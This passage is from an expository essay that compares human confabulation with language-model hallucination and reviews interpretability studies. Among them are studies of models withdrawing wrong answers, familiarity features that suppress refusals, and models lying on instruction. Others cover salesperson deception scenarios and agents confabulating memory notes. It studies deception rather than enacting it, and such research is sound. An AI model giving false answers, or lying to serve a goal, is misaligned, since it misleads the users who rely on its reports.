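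The theory also predicts that patients with faulty checking will make more errors in fluency tests, but the evidence for this is less favourable. In a 1996 study, Schnider and colleagues counted repeated words and broken rules in a verbal fluency test. Patients who acted on false beliefs made about as many of these errors as the others, and patients who made more fluency errors did not make more intrusions in word lists. The study had 16 patients, so it could have missed a modest link.

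The supposed spy also took a category fluency test. The published table lists eight errors and no words for him, but the labels are probably swapped, because the table gives a percentile beside the eight, as it does beside the word count for his letter test. If so, the patient who gave the most false answers in the interview produced a very short list, eight words, with no errors.

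## Does a language model register that an item is invented?

Researchers can question a language model about its list afterwards, as an examiner can ask a patient whether a carrot is an animal. They can also record the model's activations while it writes, in far more detail than any brain scan provides.

When a model lists a beetle that does not exist, it may have learned too little about beetles to tell that the name is invented. It may have learned enough to reject the name but failed to use that knowledge while writing. Or it may have represented the name as false and written it anyway. Only in this last case could the item be a lie, and the model would still need an aim to mislead the reader, since novelists write names they know are invented without lying.

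### John McCain and Phoenix

He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, asked Llama 3.3 70B to name politicians born in Phoenix, Arizona. It listed John McCain, Barry Goldwater and Kyrsten Sinema, of whom only Goldwater was born there. The researchers then asked the model five times, separately from the list, where McCain was born. Four answers correctly gave a naval air station in the Panama Canal Zone, and one gave Phoenix.

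This does not show that the model registered its errors when it wrote the list. The check required it to recall a place from a name, while the list required the reverse, and language models often learn a fact in one direction without being able to use it in the other. McCain also represented Arizona in the Senate for three decades, so his name and the state's often appear together in text. A person might make a similar mistake by saying "Sydney" when asked to name capital cities, then answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Five answers are also a small sample, compatible with a true success rate from about 28 to 99 per cent.

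Separate checks are still a good way to remove errors. He and colleagues kept a name only if at least three of the five answers supported it. If each answer is independently right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time. Only Goldwater passed. But when they gave Llama 3.3 70B this result and told it to add nothing, it wrote that Sandra Day O'Connor, the Supreme Court judge, was also born in Phoenix, although she was born in El Paso, Texas.

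### Right answers inside wrong ones

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for right answers in the activations of models that answered wrongly. They asked eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 short factual questions each and recorded the activations just before the answer. They counted the right answer as readable if its first token scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

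The researchers read the activations in three ways. They could read the right answer in 23 to 43 per cent of errors, depending on the method and the model. Picking one of nine tokens at random would succeed 11 per cent of the time, and a control method trained on random labels succeeded in 10 to 15 per cent of errors. The activations therefore often contained some trace of the right answer, but all three methods found it in only 10 to 16 per cent of errors.

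What a model writes depends on its final scores. If $z_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the right answer's first token and $z_{\text{rival}}$ is the highest score of any other word, the margin is

$$M = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}$$

If a model gives the right city a score of 11.5 and another city 12, the right city's margin is −0.5, so under greedy choice the model names the wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson changed the final activations to favour the right token as strongly as in typical successful answers. The models then chose the right first token in 83 to 92 per cent of the cases they had originally got wrong, but completed the right answer in only 31 to 38 per cent of those cases.

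This repair requires knowing the right answer in advance, and it worked no better when the answer was readable. A readable answer is therefore not one the model was about to give, and Ruscio and Thompson warn against treating it as a belief.

For some facts, a model also answered correctly under one question layout and wrongly under another. Copying activations from the successful run into the failed one restored the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with at most 12 per cent when the activations came from a different question. If changing the layout alone can make a fact unavailable, a correct answer to a separate question is weak evidence that the fact was available to the model while it wrote a list.

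### Taking back a wrong answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models withdraw wrong answers without being asked to check them. Some questions asked for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". Others named a little-known parent and asked for their famous child. Yang and Jia kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when questioned separately. For example, they would keep "Hillary Clinton" if the model separately gave Chicago as her birthplace. They then let the model continue writing after its answer.

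The models seldom withdrew their answers. On the birthplace questions, Llama 3.1 8B withdrew 26 per cent of its wrong answers, Olmo 2 7B 13 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 11 per cent. On the questions about famous children, they withdrew 15, 1.5 and 3 per cent respectively.

A model might leave an error uncorrected because it treats the answer as true at that moment, or because it treats the answer as false and does not say so. To decide between these explanations, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, on 2,400 other questions, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The probe's score was a poor predictor of whether the models' own answers were correct, but it predicted much better whether the models would withdraw them. The researchers call this score the model's momentary belief, and conclude that models stand by wrong answers because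 they "believe" them while writing.

They tested this by steering the models with the difference between the average activations after right answers and after wrong ones, which they added or subtracted at the last token of a new answer. Pushing the activations towards "wrong" made the models withdraw over 70 per cent of all their answers, and pushing towards "right" almost stopped withdrawals. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions.

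| Condition | Wrong answers withdrawn | Withdrawals that concerned a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 26% | 90% |
| with the word "is" added after the answer | 57% | 83% |
| "is" added, pushed towards "wrong" | 97% | 50% |
| "is" added, pushed towards "right" | 32% | 98% |
| after training to judge its own answers | 85% | 78% |

Pushing the model towards "wrong" made it withdraw nearly all its wrong answers, but half the answers it withdrew were right. The push gave it no new knowledge. After it was trained to judge its answers, the model withdrew them more selectively, and the probe's scores more closely matched whether they were right.

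The second row suggests a simpler reason why some errors go uncorrected, which is that the model stops too soon. Llama ended its reply immediately after the answer 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers made it continue by adding the word "is", without intervening on its activations, it withdrew more than twice as many wrong answers. Adding "is" made no difference on the questions about famous children. Lists may give a model even less opportunity to correct itself, because one item is usually followed by the next.

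If the probe measures belief, these errors were not lies. But the probe learned to separate right answers from wrong ones written by GPT-4 Turbo, so it may respond to something that often accompanies right answers, such as familiarity. The belief interpretation is supported by the fact that the direction the researchers took from the training material predicted and controlled withdrawals, although that material had nothing to do with withdrawing answers. The researchers left out models that reason at length before answering, which often correct themselves.

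### How familiar names switch off refusal

A model that detected a gap in its knowledge could decline to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal signal of such gaps in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown names. One of the unknown-name features responded to altered versions of real names, "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

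These features affect what a model does. When the researchers strengthened the feature for unknown names, the chatbot version of the smaller model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that feature made refusals much rarer. Strengthening a feature for known names led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in larger models. The researchers had found the features in the base model, which suggests that chatbot training reused an existing signal.

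Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, seems to refuse by default. Features that promote "I apologize" become active whenever a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin because the name is unfamiliar. When researchers strengthened the features for known answers in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

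A half-familiar name can stop a model from refusing even when it cannot retrieve the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. Features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough brought the refusal back. Asked about a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, the model declined. A model may therefore be more likely to give a false answer about a slightly familiar name than about an unfamiliar one. This is only part of the mechanism. The researchers often had to change features by far more than they normally vary, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan.

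A request for 40 beetles contains no unfamiliar name, so the default refusal may be off from the start. If the model then writes an invented name, a feature for unknown names might respond to it as it did to "20 Angry Men", in which case the model would register the name as unfamiliar just after writing it. Researchers could test this by recording the feature after every item in a long list.

Even a strong response would not mean that the model had identified the beetle as invented, because a rare beetle and an imaginary one might be equally unfamiliar to it. Ferrando and colleagues tested the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, and the features for unknown names responded to those more often too.

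### Errors that look like recall

Familiarity also affects which errors researchers can detect from a model's internal states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted 8,787 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B by how much each depended on the name in the question. They blocked the flow of information from the name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they called the error associated. One such error is the false claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has many real links to. Otherwise they called the error unassociated, as when a model with no knowledge of a Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland.

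They then tested methods for detecting errors from the model's internal workings. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would score 0.5. The methods scored 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. When they trained a model to refuse, it learned to refuse 82 per cent of the questions behind unassociated errors but only 33 per cent of those behind associated errors.

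Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. Some of the difference follows from how they sorted the errors, since they classed errors as associated when these depended on the name as strongly as correct answers do. But that dependence alone would not necessarily make the detectors fail.

Errors about famous people are fewer but harder to detect, because a larger share of them are associated errors. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94 per cent of all answers were unassociated errors and 1 per cent were associated errors. For the most-viewed subjects, the figures were 34 and 14 per cent.

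Listing McCain among people born in Phoenix, or Pluto among the planets, looks like an associated error. An invented beetle has fewer real associations, so the model's activations for it may differ more from those for a recalled name. If so, models would register inventions better than misplaced items. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments asked for one fact about a given subject, not a list of names.

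Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, show that models can be highly certain of a wrong answer even when they have the correct knowledge. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) reports that the probability a model assigns to its own answer is a useful sign of doubt, but misses cases where the model is confidently wrong.

A model's activations may add little to what its output already reveals about errors. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from all the output information available when a model answers. Adding activations raised its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. If activations clearly recorded that an answer was false, the gain should have been larger, unless the detector could not read that record.

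The internal signal carries some information about truth. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested this by training Mistral 7B on different material to write biographies and checking the model's claims against Wikipedia.

| Training material | Claims supported |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 55% |
| the model's own text, claims chosen at random | 53% |
| the model's own text, claims chosen by checking Wikipedia | 70% |
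| the model's own text, claims chosen by a probe of its activations | 77% |

The probe worked best in this comparison, although *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) notes that the claims it selected were less factual than those checked against Wikipedia. The probe probably worked best because it picks out claims the model can recall reliably, which would fit the finding that activations reflect recall. It was still trained on labels based on Wikipedia, so the standard of truth did not come from the model alone.

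### Lying on instruction

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, separate lying from hallucination with two probabilities:

$$P(\text{hallucination}) = 1 - P(\text{truth})$$

$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$$

One measure is the chance of a wrong answer to an ordinary question, and the other is the chance of a wrong answer when the prompt gives the model a reason to say something false. The prompt therefore determines intent, and any wrong answer to the second kind of prompt counts as a lie.

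Suppose a model does not know the answers to 20 of 100 questions and gets them wrong whatever the prompt says. If it also answers the other 80 wrongly when told to lie, the formula gives a lying rate of 100 per cent. The 80-point increase in the error rate is a better measure of the instruction's effect. Huan and colleagues say that lying requires knowing the truth, but their formula does not include this condition. In one experiment they reduced the problem by using only questions that the model rarely got wrong.

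The missing aim to mislead is harder to fix. One of the researchers' prompts reads "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" A model that answers "Sydney" gives the user the lie they asked for and deceives nobody. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes a similar objection, using the example of a system that tosses coins to choose between "will" and "will not" in a statement about insider trading. Some results may look deceptive, but a human wrote the deceptive content and the coins have no aim. In the researchers' other scenario, a model plays a salesperson trying to sell a product at any cost. This is a better test because the prompt gives the model a goal without telling it to say something false.

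The experiments with direct instructions still show how a model produces falsehoods on request. When researchers told Llama 3.1 8B to lie about Australia's capital, its intermediate layers favoured candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" before the answer began. Silencing the 12 attention heads that mattered most for lying, out of 1,024, reduced the model's rate of false answers to about its ordinary error rate. In another example, the model was told to lie and called Jeff Bezos a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads silenced it correctly described him as the founder of Amazon.

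Researchers could run a similar experiment on invented list items by asking a model for a list of beetles, without telling it to lie, and silencing the same heads. If the model still invented names, it would not be producing them in the way it produces falsehoods on request. If it stopped inventing names but still gave valid ones, deception would become a more plausible explanation, though the heads might also serve a more general purpose, such as writing fiction.

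Some writers use "deception" more broadly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides deception into behavioural and strategic forms, and only the strategic form requires a goal. False claims about the world can belong to either. An honest mistake about beetles could therefore count as behavioural deception, so the term can cover both errors and lies.

### Inventions that become memories

A model's inventions can also end up in its parametric knowledge. In reinforcement learning, a model often writes out its reasoning and receives a reward if the final answer is right. The reward strengthens everything in the response, including any false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona, corrects itself, and then answers correctly.

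They trained six open models on factual questions and collected false statements from the rewarded responses. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question, with the false claim and three other plausible options, and put it to versions of the model saved during training. If $a_j$ is 1 when version $j$ picks the false claim and 0 otherwise, and the model first produced the claim at version $p$ out of $T$, the memorisation score is

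$$m = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a_j - a_p$$

The score measures how much more often a model picked a set of false claims after training on them than before, so a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would score 5 percentage points. The average was 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set. Correcting a false statement within the reasoning made almost no difference, and claims from harder questions tended to score higher. The models also became less likely to abstain from the claims, by 7.23 per cent on average.

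Picking a claim from four options is easier than stating it unprompted, so the scores do not show how often a model would repeat the claim in a list. The researchers also found that the probability of generating the false statements rose sharply after training on them. People in Laming's reanalysis similarly repeated their earlier wrong guesses. Once a model has memorised an invention, its activations may look like those of ordinary recall, which would make the invention harder to detect.

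False information can also persist in notes stored outside the model. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied an agent that used the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo to do household tasks in a simulation. After each failure, the agent wrote a note about what had gone wrong, and it read its notes before trying again. In 16 tasks it kept writing nearly the same notes, and none of the 121 notes named the right object. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 notes referred to a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation stated the correct task before every attempt.

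The researchers call this "memory confabulation". They count a note as confabulated if it does not name the right object, so vague notes count as well as false ones. When they deleted the notes, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, whereas it had needed seven and eight attempts with them. It still failed to solve the other 14 within ten attempts. The paper is inconsistent about the results with notes, because it gives an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks but also counts none as solved within ten. A later model, GPT-4o mini, solved only two tasks even though all 142 of its notes named the right object.

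### Sincere, deceptive or indifferent?

An invented item could be sincere, deceptive or indifferent to truth, and different evidence would favour each reading.

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| sincere | internal signals mark the item as true, and the model relies on it in other tasks |
| deceptive | internal signals mark the item as false, and the model writes it when misleading the reader serves a goal |
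| indifferent | changing those signals makes no difference to whether the model writes the item |

The sincere reading fits errors like "Hillary Clinton" best, because the probe mostly scored such answers as if they were right. Evidence from behaviour, such as some confabulating patients packing suitcases, is weaker. The household agent acted on its false notes, which made it less successful, but language models tend to follow whatever text is in their input. A fair test would replace those notes with false ones that someone else had written. If the agent followed them just as readily, its behaviour would be little evidence of what it had taken to be true when it wrote its own.

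To show that a model is being deceptive when it invents an item, researchers would first need to find inventions that the model represents as false. *D-Score* (2026) calls an unsupported claim of this kind a "model-internal hallucination", and defines it by what an ideal probe would read from the model's internal information. Real probes fall well short of that. Researchers would also need evidence that the model aims to make someone believe a falsehood. For example, they could request the same list from a model that gains from a convincing invention and from one that does not. Training that rewards guessing can make a model fill every place in a list without any such aim. None of these experiments found such an aim behind an ordinary invented item.

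It is also hard to argue that models are completely indifferent to truth, because signals related to truth affect what they write. Features for unknown names can cause a refusal, and the signal that Yang and Jia found can make a model withdraw an answer. But these signals track truth imperfectly and often fail to prevent errors in ordinary use. "Partly indifferent" therefore seems the best description of a model that continues a list with names of the right form after it runs out of items it knows. Researchers could measure the degree of indifference by steering the signal and counting how many invented items disappear.

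All three readings depend on what counts as a belief. A person's belief usually has several roles, affecting what they answer when asked directly, what they infer and how they act. A signal that predicts withdrawals has only one of these roles. In Yang and Jia's experiments, it conflicted with the models' direct answers. A model could score "Hillary Clinton" as a correct answer to a question about people born in New York City and still say, in another conversation, that she was born in Chicago. If the signal is the model's belief, the original answer was sincere. If the direct answer expresses its belief instead, the original answer contradicted that belief, but it was a lie only if the model also aimed to mislead.
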